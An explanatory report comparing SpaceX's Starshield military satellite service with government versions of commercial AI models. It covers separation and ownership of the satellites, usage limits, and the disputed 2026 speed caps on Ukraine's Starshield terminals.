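# Starshield as a model for military versions of general-purpose AI

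## What is Starshield, and why compare it with military AI models?

Starshield is the government business of SpaceX, the American rocket and satellite company. Its best-known product is a secure communications service for armed forces and other state agencies, which relies on the satellites that carry Starlink, the internet service SpaceX sells to households and businesses. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) have begun to do something that looks similar. They take a general-purpose model that the public already uses, set it up differently for a government, and sell it for military and intelligence work. SpaceX now does both, since it bought the AI developer xAI in February 2026.

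### Starlink and Starshield

Starlink is a network of satellites in low orbit, close enough to the ground that signals make the round trip quickly. Customers connect through a terminal, an antenna and receiver about the size of a folded newspaper, which exchanges data with the satellites passing overhead. SpaceX launched the first Starlink satellites in 2019. By October 2026 the network had more than 11,000 satellites and roughly 13 million subscribers, ranging from hikers to major airlines, according to Reuters' *What is Starshield, SpaceX’s military version of Starlink?* (2026). Such figures go out of date within months. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its public share sale, gives about 9,600 satellites and 10.3 million subscribers for the end of March. Six months later the network had 11,100 satellites and 13.6 million subscribers,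 according to Telecompaper's *SpaceX Q3 revenues nearly triple on AI business expansion, Starlink growth*.

SpaceX announced Starshield in December 2022, when SatNews carried the news, with three lines of business. The company's product page, SpaceX's *Starshield*, still lists the same three:

- Communications: government users connect through Starshield terminals, with stronger encryption than Starlink's.
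- Earth observation: SpaceX launches satellites that carry sensors and delivers the processed data to the customer.
- Hosted payloads: SpaceX builds the body of a satellite (the "bus", which supplies power and steering) and the customer supplies the instrument that rides on it.

Of Starshield's three product lines, only the communications service is a version of something civilians can buy. The other two reuse Starlink's engineering, but the customer gets a different product. The comparison with AI is therefore based mainly on the communications service.

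The name causes some confusion. SpaceX describes Starshield in its prospectus as a "secure, dedicated satellite network" for the US government, but Reuters reports that the communications service uses the Starlink constellation as its backbone. Both descriptions can be true of different parts of the business, because the government has also bought its own satellites. How much the two services share is less clear. The network researcher Sascha Meinrath complained to FedScoop, a news site on US government technology, that nobody has publicly disclosed the limits of the shared equipment. FedScoop's *SpaceX differentiates between Starlink and Starshield, but the services are intertwined* also quotes the US Air Force's view that for many government users the two are "indistinguishable".

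### Dual use and government versions

European Union law calls an item "dual-use" if people can use it for both civil and military purposes, and the definition in EUR-Lex's *dual use export controls* includes software and technology. Starlink is a clear example, since the same terminal can link a cargo ship to its head office or a drone crew to its commander. It gave Ukraine's forces an important advantage early in the war with Russia. People can put an AI model to military use just as easily. A model that summarises court filings for a law firm can, without modification, summarise intercepted messages for an intelligence agency.

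A government version is a civilian product that the seller has chosen to configure for state users, with different access, controls or behaviour. This category is narrower than dual-use products, because a product can be dual-use without its maker doing anything to make it so. Starshield's communications service is the satellite example. For AI, Wildeford's *The Pentagon's War on Anthropic* credits Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, with being the first to provide custom models to national security customers.

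One reason to make a military version of a commercial product is money. In 2025, SpaceX's connectivity business, mostly Starlink, took in $11.4 billion, and the company's AI business spent $12.7 billion on capital equipment. A state that buys a military version of either business's product benefits from investment that civilian customers and shareholders largely paid for. It also gets the improvements that come with a mass market, which a product built for one ministry would lack.

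The other reason is that civilian rules can fit government users badly. For example, a question about how a nerve agent would spread through an underground railway station is alarming when it comes from an anonymous account, but a military officer planning an evacuation might routinely ask it in the same words. An AI model can't tell the two users apart from the question alone.

### How an AI model works, and what limits it

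A trained AI model consists largely of its weights, which are numbers that training adjusts until the model picks up the patterns in its data. The largest models have up to trillions of them. Weights are stored as files, and anyone with a copy can run the model on suitable computers or alter it without asking the developer. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, and Schneier on Security's *Anthropic and the Pentagon* (2026) notes that the US Department of Defense, or Pentagon, has already deployed dozens of these "open-weight" models. Other developers keep the weights of their best models private, and their customers send requests over a network and get answers back.

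Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model, usually on a much smaller set of examples than the original training used. It changes the model's weights, which changes what the model knows or how it behaves. A developer might fine-tune a model on military documents so that it handles the jargon, or on examples of answered questions so that it refuses fewer of them.

Developers train AI models to refuse certain user requests. This tendency is stored in the model's weights along with everything else it has learned, so a customer can't remove it by changing a setting. eWeek's *Pentagon and Anthropic at Odds Over Military AI Applications* reports that the Pentagon would probably still need Anthropic's cooperation, because the company trains its models to avoid steps that could lead to harm and its own staff would have to change that.

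A classifier is a program, separate from the model, that reads requests or answers and blocks or flags some of them. Because it is separate, a developer can switch it off for one customer and leave it running for everyone else.

A usage policy is the developer's written list of what customers may and may not do. It is enforced through the contract and can't block a prohibited use by itself, so it depends on someone noticing a breach and being willing to cut off the customer.

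A classifier might block the nerve-agent question before the model responds. Otherwise, the model might refuse, and even if it answered, the officer might be in breach of the usage policy. A developer that wants the officer to get an answer must choose which of these safeguards to change. Rewriting the policy or switching off the classifier leaves the model unchanged. Fine-tuning away the refusal is more drastic because it creates a second model, and someone has to test how that model behaves on everything else.

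Much military work happens on classified networks, which handle secret material and are kept apart from the public internet. A model for such a network must run on approved computers inside it, where the developer may see little or nothing of what users ask. The Pentagon grades the security of cloud computing by "impact level". Level 5 covers sensitive but unclassified data, and levels 6 and 7 are used for classified networks. These levels describe the computers and who is allowed near them, not what the model will refuse.

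### Five questions for either technology

A "government version" could be the commercial product with new prices, or a separate system built from scratch. The same five questions help distinguish such cases for both satellites and AI models.

1. What do the two versions physically share? With Starshield the answer includes satellites, and FedScoop reported that a failure in Starlink's core software interrupted Starshield as well. With AI, the shared part might be a data centre, or it might be the weights. Two copies of the same weights can run in buildings that have no connection to each other, so a fault in one building's equipment need not touch the other, though any flaw in the weights will be present in both.

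2. What has the seller configured differently? Starshield's communications service adds encryption and its own terminals, which affect how a message travels and who can read it. An AI developer can make changes of that kind too. It can also change the model's answers, for which a communications link has no obvious counterpart.

3. Who may use it? SpaceX recommends Starlink to civil, state and local agencies in the United States and directs military buyers to Starshield. The line is loose in practice: the Coast Guard told FedScoop that it uses both, with Starlink on some vessels for crews' personal calls and browsing. For an AI model, access may depend on which agency someone works for and what security clearance they hold.

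4. What do the rules permit? Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, wrote in October 2026 that customers may use Starlink only for civilian or defensive activities. AI developers set comparable limits in their usage policies. A government contract may replace those limits with "any lawful use", a term that lets the state use the model for whatever the law allows.

5. Who can change the service or stop it? Musk's post came after Ukraine complained that SpaceX had restricted its military-grade service. He answered that the US government owns and controls Starshield systems, and that the military or the president decides any limits on them. A satellite network needs an operator every day, so somebody always has a hand on the switch. A copy of a model's weights can keep running after its developer has walked away, and for AI the answer therefore depends heavily on who holds the copy.

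Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. Two services could use identical satellites but be controlled by different people, and a model could run on a sealed military network but behave exactly like the public version.

### What is in dispute

Musk's post gives a reason for having two versions. Offensive military action, he wrote, would be "inappropriate for a commercial company", so it belongs on a system that the government controls. On this view, the company keeps its civilian rules, and officials who answer to voters, legislatures and courts are responsible for military use. Many in the Pentagon think the same way about AI. According to eWeek, they believe elected leaders and commanders should make operational decisions, and they worry that a private firm's restrictions could interfere when events move fast.

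Emil Michael, a Pentagon official who negotiated with Anthropic, recalled in an account published by The Republic that the company kept offering exceptions for particular uses, such as a drone swarm. He objected that he could not predict everything the military might want from AI over the next 20 years. The Pentagon then began to insist on "all lawful use". Anthropic disputes parts of his version. Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) reported that three other leading developers were also negotiating terms with the Pentagon in February 2026. Michael later said that Google, OpenAI and xAI had agreed to the "all lawful use" wording.

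The argument against a separate military version is that it may drop the limits that matter most in military use. Anthropic wanted guarantees that the Pentagon would not use its technology for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, according to Chalfant (2026), in *Debatable*. Hardly any civilian customer has the weapons or personal data to do either on a large scale, so a ban on these uses has little effect except in the version sold to a state. Requiring only that uses be "lawful" may also permit a good deal. For example, one of Michael's complaints was that Anthropic's terms would have barred the bulk collection of public information about people.

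Changing a model might also have unintended effects. Understanding AI's *the pentagon is making a mistake* warns that training an "amoral" Claude for military use could produce a model that misbehaves in unexpected ways. Strengthening the encryption on a satellite link carries no comparable risk, because it doesn't change the message that the recipient reads.

Some critics doubt that a single company's limits achieve much. The Pentagon has many other models to choose from, as Schneier on Security points out, and developers cannot withdraw open-weight models once they are released. If these alternatives are good enough, a company that keeps its limits changes little except whose model the military uses. But the Pentagon threatened to end Anthropic's contract and declare it a supply-chain risk, which suggests that Anthropic's model would be hard to replace.

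## How is Starshield kept apart from Starlink?

The separation depends on which part of Starshield a customer buys. Users of the communications service share Starlink's satellites with households, and SpaceX separates the two groups with different terminals, extra encryption and different connections on the ground. A government can also attach its own instruments or satellites to SpaceX's network. For more separation, it can buy satellites that no civilian uses.

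### Three degrees of separation

Britain uses the least separate form of Starshield. Its defence ministry told Reuters that the service has its own terminals and network gateways but shares Starlink's satellites, ground stations and other infrastructure on land, according to Geo News' *What is Starshield and how does it differ from Starlink?* (2026). Military and civilian traffic may therefore pass through the same satellite at the same time. Britain began moving operational military traffic onto the service around the start of 2026. The ministry says it uses ordinary Starlink only for non-operational purposes, such as letting deployed personnel contact their families, according to Großwald's *Britain Among First Outside the US to Move Military Traffic*.

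Besides supplying the instrument for a hosted payload, a government can build a whole satellite and fit it with one of Starlink's laser terminals, which send data between satellites as light. SpaceX says this lets the satellite join the Starshield network. The Space Force, the branch of the US military responsible for satellites, has also hired three other companies to develop prototype laser terminals. The Space Force wants all its satellites to be able to connect to MILNET, a military communications constellation it is buying from SpaceX, according to Breaking Defense's *Space Force is contracting with SpaceX for new, secretive MILNET SATCOM network*. In these arrangements the government owns some of the equipment, but its data still crosses a network that SpaceX built.

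In its most separate form, Starshield is a constellation of dedicated satellites. By mid-2025 SpaceX had launched nearly 200 Starshield satellites for the National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), the agency that runs America's spy satellites, according to Station HYPO (2025). The Pentagon has also bought communications satellites for missile warning. SpaceX builds all of these with Starlink's technology and launches them on the same rockets, but they don't serve households. A customer with dedicated satellites may still keep a link to the civilian network. For example, the terminals for MILNET can also connect to Starlink.

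### The path of one message

Suppose a military unit in the field uses the communications service to send its position to headquarters. The message starts at a Starshield terminal, which may have a lot in common with a commercial Starlink terminal. In *Army Reserve Soldiers use SpaceX's Starshield technology* (Chavez, 2025), a US Army Reserve signals officer called his unit's Starshield antenna "Starlink's high-speed dish" and said it ran on a five-terabyte global data plan.

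The terminal encrypts the message before sending it. Starlink already encrypts civilian customers' data from end to end, and Starshield adds what SpaceX calls "high-assurance" cryptography, meant for military requirements. Which ciphers it uses and who holds the keys are not public. If only the unit and its headquarters hold the keys, SpaceX can't read the messages its satellites carry. Whoever runs the network can still tell roughly where the terminal is and when it is busy, because a satellite has to aim its signal at the terminal.

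The encrypted message then goes up to whichever Starlink satellite is in a good position overhead, and the unit competes with civilians for capacity. Doug Dawson, a telecoms consultant, points out in CircleID's *Starlink's Other Network* that a satellite has limited bandwidth for any one area, so a heavy user leaves less for others nearby. He was writing about mobile phone masts, but the same limit applies to a brigade headquarters. SpaceX doesn't say on its Starshield page whose traffic gets priority when demand in an area is high.

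If the satellite has no ground station in view, it passes the message by laser to another satellite, which may pass it on again. A terminal in the middle of an ocean, or in a country with no ground station, can therefore still reach headquarters. For the communications service, these laser links also belong to Starlink.

The message comes down at a ground station, which in the British arrangement also handles Starlink traffic. It then reaches a network gateway, where data leaves SpaceX's network for another one. Britain has separate gateways, so its military messages separate from civilian traffic at this point. The public doesn't know whether the American service works the same way.

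Software continually chooses which satellite serves a terminal and which route the data takes. This network management is the hardest part to separate, because the same satellites serve Starshield and Starlink users at once. When the Space Force first bought Starshield service, it paid SpaceX to provide network management, among other things. A fault in Starlink's core software also interrupted Starshield, which suggests that the two services share at least some of this software, but how much is not public.

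### Three descriptions of the same business

The prospectus phrase "secure, dedicated satellite network" fits the satellites that SpaceX has built for the NRO and the Space Force, but not the communications service, which Reuters accurately describes as having Starlink as its backbone. According to an Air Force spokesperson quoted by Verdict, the Space Force's own contract was for "Starshield end-to-end service via the Starlink constellation", which supports Reuters' description.

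Musk says that the two systems are separate and that the US government owns and controls Starshield. His account is harder to reconcile with the rest. The US government can own the satellites it has bought, but the communications service runs on satellites SpaceX owns. It is particularly hard to see what the US government would own in the British service, which uses Starlink's satellites and ground stations. SpaceX also tells investors in the same prospectus that "we operate Starshield".

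Musk may mean that the government gives the orders, which a company can follow whether or not the government owns the equipment. If so, "controlled" is a claim about who has authority over the service, and the design of the satellites can't show whether it is true. That authority became important in Ukraine in October 2026.

### Who owns and who operates the satellites

The main US contracts on the public record give different answers.

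| Contract | Value | What it buys | Owner of the satellites | Operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NRO, 2021 | $1.8 billion (reported) | Spy satellites | US government | Not public |
| Space Force, 2023 | Up to $70 million | Communications over Starlink | SpaceX | SpaceX |
| Space Force, 26 May 2026 | $2.29 billion | Military data network | US government | US government, according to the Space Force |
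| Space Force, 29 May 2026 | $4.16 billion | Satellites that track aircraft | Probably US government | US government, according to one news report |

Reuters reported in 2024 that the NRO had bought a constellation of spy satellites. The agency had still not publicly acknowledged the contract in mid-2025, and its 2021 date and $1.8 billion value come from press reports. It is also secret whether NRO staff or SpaceX employees fly the satellites day to day.

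The 2023 contract was much smaller. It committed $15 million by the end of that September and served more than 50 military users, which Verdict calls "mission partners". The Space Force bought a service and no satellites. It has since placed further orders for Starshield terminals that link to Starlink, through a programme that lets it spend up to $13 billion with a pool of suppliers over ten years. It has not disclosed how much of that goes to SpaceX.

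MILNET is the best-documented case of divided responsibility, although accounts of it differ. Colonel Jeff Weisler, who commanded the Space Force unit in charge of military satellite communications, described it in 2025 as a constellation of more than 480 satellites that the government would own and SpaceX would operate. A Space Force "mission director" would tell the company's staff what to do and when. The Space Force was paying, but officials told Breaking Defense that the NRO managed the contract under its own secret agreement with SpaceX.

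The line between the spy satellites and MILNET is also unclear. Defense Daily's *USSF MILNET Block II to Link With SDA Proliferated Warfighter Space Architecture* describes a first MILNET block of around 200 NRO satellites for communications and, eventually, for tracking vehicles on the ground. SpaceX had launched about that many Starshield satellites for the agency's intelligence work, so the two groups may be largely the same spacecraft.

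The Space Force later renamed MILNET the Space Data Network Backbone. It is meant to carry data between sensors, commanders and weapons, passing it from satellite to satellite by laser. The $2.29 billion award of May 2026 requires SpaceX to deliver a "fully operational prototype capability" by the end of 2027, according to *U.S. Space Force Advances Space Data Network Backbone for Global Warfighter Connectivity* by Space Systems Command, which buys the Space Force's equipment.

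A spokesperson for the command said the government would both own and operate the network, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *USSF Gives SpaceX $2.29 Billion for ‘Backbone’ of New Data Network*. This differs, at least formally, from Weisler's description. Operating the network could mean that military staff will fly the satellites themselves, or that they will direct SpaceX employees who do, which is roughly what Weisler described.

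The size of the network is also uncertain. Budget documents provide for 13 satellites in 2026 and 21 in 2027, far short of 480. The command would not say how many satellites the network will have, or whether the prototype will use some already in orbit.

Less is known about the aircraft-tracking satellites. They are supposed to find and follow moving aircraft from orbit, which militaries have mostly done with radar planes and ground stations. Space Systems Command's *U.S. Space Force Accelerates Fielding Space Based Airborne Target Indicator Program* promises a constellation by 2028 but doesn't name an owner or operator. The Space Force has asked Congress for $7 billion in the 2027 budget to buy such satellites, which suggests that the government will own them. Space4Peace's *Space Force awards SpaceX $4.16 billion to build satellite network*, a repost of a news report, adds that SpaceX will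 probably use its Starshield design and that the US government operates Starshield systems. The claim about government operation is wrong for Starshield as a whole, since the communications service is an exception, but it may well be right for these satellites.

In August 2026 SpaceX valued its Starshield contracts with the US government at more than $6 billion. Most of that comes from the two May awards, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX Wins More Than $6 Billion in Starshield Government Contracts* (2026). So most of the Starshield money SpaceX has announced is for dedicated satellites, even though the communications service is the part that most resembles a military version of a civilian product.

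### What sharing buys

A large constellation is expensive to maintain. SpaceX estimates that its satellites have useful lives of three to five years, so a network of 11,000 needs roughly 2,200 to 3,700 new ones every year to stay the same size. The Space Force's budget provides for 34 data-network satellites over two years. A military that rents capacity on Starlink gets worldwide coverage from a fleet it could hardly justify building itself, and millions of civilian subscribers help pay for the replacement satellites.

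Having thousands of satellites also makes the network harder to destroy. If an enemy shoots one down, another soon comes into view and the terminal connects to it, so the attacker has used a costly weapon to cause a short interruption. SpaceX can also replace lost satellites quickly because it has its own rockets and a running production line.

It is unclear how much of the saving reaches the customer. *Pentagon spars with SpaceX over Starlink price hike during Iran war* (Jeans, 2026) describes a dispute in 2026 over the price of satellite services for military drones. SpaceX argued that some customers who were paying about $5,000 per terminal for Starlink should have been on a Starshield service at about $25,000. Where both services use the same satellites, the difference can't be the price of a second constellation. Some of it presumably pays for encryption and support, and some may reflect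 what the Pentagon can afford. Britain reportedly pays only slightly more for Starshield than for Starlink, though Britain and the US may be buying quite different packages.

The Pentagon's bargaining position could weaken. As of April 2026, SpaceX was the only supplier of the data network's backbone, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *USSF Budget Offers First Glimpse at Plans for ‘Space Data Network’*, although the Space Force was looking for a second. The Space Force also wants to stop funding later batches of the Transport Layer, a separate government constellation, and use the backbone instead, according to DefenseScoop's *Space Force awards $2.29B deal to SpaceX to accelerate ‘backbone’ SATCOM network* (2026), but Congress would have to agree.

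### What sharing costs

Having thousands of satellites protects a network against the loss of a few, but a mistake in the software that runs them all can still interrupt every user at once, military or civilian. For now, Starshield's communications service is therefore a poor backup for Starlink, because the same mistake could interrupt both. Dawson thinks SpaceX is probably working towards full independence for the military service, but that is a guess.

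The other risk is to civilians. In 2022, a few months before SpaceX announced Starshield, Russia threatened Western satellites that were supporting Ukraine. SpaceX now warns investors that some foreign governments have publicly discussed using anti-satellite weapons against Starlink, a warning highlighted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Buried Deep in SpaceX’s Pre-IPO Disclosures* (2026). Under the laws of war, a civilian object can become a lawful target if its use makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage. A satellite that relays orders to a drone crew could meet that test even if it also connects a hospital.

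Separate terminals and gateways do very little to protect civilian systems from attack. They keep military messages secret and route them to the right place, but an enemy who wants to stop those messages still has to attack satellites that civilians use. Shared ground stations have the same problem, and they are on a country's territory and much easier to reach than anything in orbit. Dedicated satellites would, in principle, give the enemy a purely military target. But if their users can switch to Starlink when those satellites fail, as MILNET's terminals would allow, the enemy has a reason to attack both.

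## Who can restrict Starshield, and what happened in Ukraine?

As of early 2023, SpaceX's terms of service for Starlink, its civilian network, stated that the company had not designed or intended the service for use with "offensive or defensive weaponry". Musk's version of the rule in October 2026 was looser, because it allowed defensive activities. Either version is hard to enforce. The network can detect a terminal's location and speed, but not whether the drone carrying it is chasing another drone or heading for an oil refinery. The limits on Ukraine's forces have therefore depended on location or speed, which are poor guides to whether a use is defensive.

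### Limits on Starlink in 2022 and 2023

The best-known case involved Crimea, which Russia has occupied since 2014. In September 2022 Ukraine sent drone boats carrying explosives towards the Russian fleet at Sevastopol, and they lost their Starlink connection as they approached the coast. Walter Isaacson wrote in his 2023 biography of Musk that Musk had told engineers to switch off coverage within 100 km of Crimea. Musk replied that there had been no coverage to switch off, and that he had refused an urgent Ukrainian request to extend it to Sevastopol because he did not want SpaceX to be complicit in a major act of war. Isaacson accepted the correction. Musk later added that US sanctions prevented SpaceX from serving Crimea without the government's permission.

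Reuters reported in 2025 that Musk ordered staff to cut coverage in the southern region of Kherson during Ukraine's counteroffensive in the autumn of 2022, and that advancing units lost contact with their drones. SpaceX called the report inaccurate. If Reuters was right, Musk cut off service that Ukrainian troops already had, which he denied doing in Crimea.

In February 2023, SpaceX president Gwynne Shotwell said publicly that the company had never meant for Ukraine to use Starlink as part of a weapon and had taken steps to restrict its use for controlling drones.

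The US government also had some influence over the civilian service through requests, but SpaceX decided whether to grant them. The Biden administration asked SpaceX to activate Starlink in Ukraine to support the Ukrainian military, and to switch it off for Iranian-backed militias in Yemen and Lebanon, according to former officials quoted in The Straits Times' *US has for years asked Musk to alter Starlink service in Ukraine* (2026). The Trump administration later asked for service in Iran to help anti-government protesters.

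### The Pentagon becomes the customer

Starshield was supposed to give the government control over such decisions. In September 2023, during the argument over Crimea, Musk wrote that Starlink needed to be a civilian network and that the US government would own Starshield and the Space Force would control it. The Pentagon had confirmed a few months earlier that it was buying Starlink service for Ukraine.

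By December 2024 two Pentagon contracts gave 3,000 terminals in Ukraine access to Starshield, according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Gets US Contract to Expand Ukraine’s Access to Starshield* (2024). The first 500 were already connected. The other 2,500 were Starlink terminals that Ukraine was already using, and the new contract gave them an encrypted signal that is harder to hack or jam. The signal still travelled over Starlink, so SpaceX could turn a civilian terminal into a military one without launching anything.

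Ukraine uses Starlink for battlefield communications and logistics, and Starshield for reconnaissance drones and for intercepting Russian attack drones (Ravid, 2026, *Zelensky says Musk-owned satellite system throttled again*). It gets Starshield through an agreement with the US government. Ukrainian units depend on the network, but the Pentagon pays for it and SpaceX runs it.

### October 2026, day by day

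Relations between Kyiv and Washington were already bad. Trump blamed Ukraine's strikes on Russian refineries for high energy prices, which were hurting his party before the November elections. At a meeting in Miami on 9 October, his envoys told Ukrainian officials that Washington was frustrated with the strikes, according to The Straits Times' *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House* (2026). American officials also threatened to stop sharing intelligence about Russian missile launches.

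- **Night of 13–14 October.** Starshield terminals on fast-moving platforms began to lose their connection. Most reports put the cut-off at about 160 km/h, but some Ukrainian defence sources saw problems at 110–120 km/h, according to h.ua's *White House ordered limits on SpaceX Starshield service for Ukraine, sources say* (2026).
- **14 October.** Ukrainian units cancelled or lost missions. Russia launched one of its largest air attacks of the war the same day. President Volodymyr Zelensky appealed publicly to Musk, and in the evening Ukraine's defence ministry said the terminals were working at speeds of up to 160 km/h.
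- **15 October.** The ministry said service in motion was back, but the cap remained. Some units reported that their connections were normal again.
- **22 October.** Trump said the service was running at full speed again. A senior European official said the cap was still in place.
- **23 October.** Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Zelensky, said he had seen no sign that anyone had lifted it.
- **24 October.** Sources in the defence ministry said terminals were working above 161 km/h again, according to RBC-Ukraine's *SpaceX explains Starshield speed restrictions imposed on Ukraine* (2026).

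The worst of the disruption lasted about a day, but the speed cap stayed in place for about ten days. Yevhen Karas, who commands a Ukrainian drone regiment, told AP that the initial shutdown was short but that "some missions failed, and we lost drones" (*What to know about Starshield and why its disruption rattled Ukraine's forces*, 2026).

A limit of 160 km/h doesn't affect a soldier in a trench and barely affects a truck, but it is a serious constraint on drones. The Shahed, the propeller-driven attack drone that Russia launches in large numbers, cruises at roughly 180 km/h, so an interceptor that loses its link above 160 km/h can't catch one from behind. Russia's newer jet-powered drones are much faster, and one model can reach 600 km/h (Katola, 2026, *100% of Starshield missions were failing by day three*).

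Ukraine's strike drones, by contrast, could keep their link by flying slowly, but this gave Russian interceptors more time to reach them. Rob Lee, a military analyst at the Foreign Policy Research Institute, described this effect when the cap returned in November. A speed limit can therefore interfere with attacks on Russian refineries or supply lines, but it also weakens the defence of Ukrainian cities, a use that Musk's civilian rule would allow.

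### Who gave the order?

Musk answered on 15 October that the US government owned and controlled Starshield, so SpaceX had nothing to decide. Reuters' reporting that day partly supported him. Two US officials and a Western official said the order came from inside the White House, and that Pentagon leaders received a message that Ukraine's service needed to be slowed. The officials didn't say who in the White House had made the decision or who was responsible for carrying it out. A senior Ukrainian official said Kyiv called the White House, State Department and Pentagon, and was also told that the White House had made the decision.

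A senior US official responded that "no such request was ever made by the president". The White House did not say whether someone else there had made one. It called the disruption a "technical malfunction" and said that it did not control SpaceX, according to h.ua's summary of Axios' reporting. Zelensky rejected the technical explanation, said the restrictions reflected political will, and called them a "big mistake" that would lead to deaths.

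Other reports said Musk was behind the restrictions. *Musk pushed Trump to slow Starlink in Ukraine, weakening air defenses* (Murdoch, 2026) recounts a Telegraph report that he had urged Trump to restrict the service. On 20 October, the Wall Street Journal's *Musk Ordered Starlink Slowdown That Blindsided Ukraine* (Ward, Andrews and Dawsey, 2026) reported that Musk himself had ordered the cap and that this caused confusion inside the administration. The Journal's sources said that he and Trump discussed it by phone soon after it became public, and one said they had also discussed it beforehand. Reuters could not immediately verify the story (*Musk ordered slowdown of Starlink service used by Ukraine’s military, WSJ reports*, 2026), but people familiar with the matter also told CBS News that Musk's decision had led to the restrictions (*Musk chose to restrict Ukraine's access to SpaceX satellite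 network, sources say*).

The administration's public statements didn't settle the matter. *'It wasn’t me, and I don’t think it was Elon'* (Arhirova, 2026) collects several of them. Trump said that he wasn't responsible and that he didn't think Musk was either. Vice President JD Vance hinted that the White House and Musk had coordinated, while Secretary of State Marco Rubio and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth denied that the administration was involved at all. When Trump announced that the service was back, he said "he put it back", apparently meaning Musk. The next day Trump said he had not spoken to Musk about Ukraine's access, which contradicts the Journal's account of the phone call.

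The technical explanation is the hardest to believe. The reported limit of 161 km/h is 100 miles per hour, and a round number looks much more like a setting than a fault. An existing limit may still have been applied to the wrong terminals by mistake, but that would not explain why Kyiv heard that the limit was a White House decision, or why Reuters' sources described a message to the Pentagon.

The reports about the White House and Musk are easier to reconcile. Musk could have wanted the cap and got someone in the White House to agree, who then told the Pentagon. The Journal's sources also said that SpaceX representatives phoned the White House during the uproar because they wanted both sides to say they had coordinated in advance. That may have been true, or SpaceX may have wanted political cover for a decision it had already made. Nearly all the evidence comes from anonymous sources, some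 of whom had an obvious interest in blaming the other side.

Members of Congress from both parties asked for answers. Thom Tillis, a Republican senator, announced an investigation into the Pentagon's role and planned to refer the matter to its inspector general, an internal watchdog. Richard Blumenthal, a Democratic senator, announced an inquiry into how the service had slowed. The White House also investigated informally, according to the Journal. It is odd that it needed to if, as Musk said, the president ultimately decides such limits.

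### The cap returns in November

Ukraine's access at higher speeds lasted less than three weeks. On 12 November Zelensky said that Starshield was again cutting out above 161 km/h, along the whole front line and in Russian-occupied parts of Ukraine. A Ukrainian official told Ravid that the restrictions affected 10% of missions on the first day and 50% on the second, and were causing every mission to fail by the third. The official presumably meant missions that relied on Starshield at speed, since Ukraine did not stop flying drones altogether.

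"This is false," a SpaceX official replied, according to *Ukraine Says Starshield Disruptions Are Back As U.S. Negotiators Meet With Putin* (Altman, 2026). "There has been no change." Three days later, RBC-Ukraine reported that Denys Sienik, Ukraine's chargé d'affaires in Washington, said SpaceX had told Ukraine the restrictions were a technical issue. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the official's statement that nothing had changed.

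The cap returned just before Trump's envoys met Vladimir Putin in Moscow, and the timing again caused suspicion. According to Katola, senior Ukrainian officials told the Financial Times that they saw the cap as pressure on Kyiv in the peace talks. The Pentagon had not explained the cap, so Ukraine could only infer a motive from its timing.

The restriction was still in place on 24 November, when Zelensky complained about it to Bloomberg, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *SpaceX still restricting Starshield for Ukrainian forces, undermining air defense* (2026). A week later, a senior NATO official said the alliance knew about the disruption but had not worked out who was making the decisions, according to the same outlet's *NATO confused about what is going on with Starshield in Ukraine* (2026).

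Vivdych (2026) reports in *Who capped Ukraine's Starshield?* that by early December Musk was saying he had restricted only Starlink. This would be consistent with his claim that Starshield belongs to the government. It might also fit SpaceX's two answers in November, if a limit meant for Starlink also affected terminals that were supposed to have Starshield service. Most of Ukraine's Starshield terminals began as Starlink terminals. But this explanation is only a guess, and it conflicts with the Journal's report that Musk deliberately slowed the military version.

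### Did the power to restrict move to the state?

Musk's argument for a government version assumes that the power to restrict it moves from the company to the state. The events in Ukraine only partly support that assumption, and how strongly they support it depends on whose account is right.

If Reuters' sources are right, the White House could set a limit and have it take effect. If the Journal's sources described the whole story, a chief executive would have restricted a service that the Pentagon was paying for, and the Pentagon contract would have made little difference since 2022. If Musk asked and somebody in the White House agreed, the state would have had a say but not much independence from the company.

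SpaceX probably made the change in every account except a pure malfunction. The speed at which a terminal loses service is a matter of network management, and SpaceX operates the network. *How Starlink disruptions affected Ukraine's battlefield operations* (PBS News, 2026) described Ukraine's Starshield service as funded by the Pentagon and operated by SpaceX. The public record doesn't show whether SpaceX needs written authorisation from an officer before it restricts a military user, or whether the Pentagon can see the settings. If SpaceX can make such a change without the Pentagon's approval, the government's control depends on the company's cooperation.

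The US government gained the power, so Ukraine, which already depended on a foreign company, now also depends on a foreign government and has to persuade both. Musk's statement about control made no exception for other allies. Public information does not make clear whether Washington could also order limits on the British service.

Supporters of Musk's position could reply that this is how military aid normally works. The United States attaches conditions to many of the weapons it gives away, and an elected president has a better claim than a businessman to decide whether American equipment helps to strike Russian refineries. This is a reasonable argument, but it requires the president to say that the decision was his. After the Crimea episode, Musk accepted that he had refused the request. In October, however, he said the government controlled Starshield, while the White House said it did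 not control SpaceX, so each could hold the other responsible.

### What an ally can do about it

Kyiv had few options when the speed cap appeared. It called officials in Washington, spoke to SpaceX and complained in public. The complaints had some effect, since service improved twice in October, first working at speeds up to 160 km/h and then at higher speeds. They worked less well in November, when the cap remained for at least two weeks. Ukraine probably can't enforce the Pentagon's contracts, because it isn't a party to them.

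Ukraine had no real alternative to Starlink or Starshield, according to *Europe and US on collision course over Starshield* (Cook, 2026). Denmark's prime minister, Mette Frederiksen, said the United States knew that Ukraine and other European countries could not protect their citizens without access to the satellites. Ukraine has begun to build its own satellite communications system, but Altman reports that even Ukrainian officials admit it won't come close to replacing SpaceX's.

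Meanwhile, Tucker and Lawrence (2026) reported in December, in *Ukraine is finding workarounds for Starlink. Its NATO allies want their own*, that Ukraine was finding workarounds and its NATO allies wanted their own systems. The restrictions may turn out to be the strongest reason for countries that can afford a rival network to want one.

### What leverage SpaceX keeps

The Pentagon is in a stronger position than Ukraine. It is Starshield's biggest customer and can withhold future contracts. Other parts of the US government license SpaceX's launches and its use of radio frequencies. The Pentagon also owns some of its Starshield satellites. The October cap affected the communications service, so it is weak evidence about whether SpaceX could restrict dedicated satellites that military staff operate.

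SpaceX nevertheless has considerable leverage. Its lack of competitors helped it in its dispute with the Pentagon over the price of drone connections. Its access to information also gives it leverage. When a terminal stops working at 161 km/h, SpaceX is in the best position to know whether and when someone changed a setting. Kyiv had to ask the company what had happened, and the answer it received was hard to reconcile with what the company told journalists.

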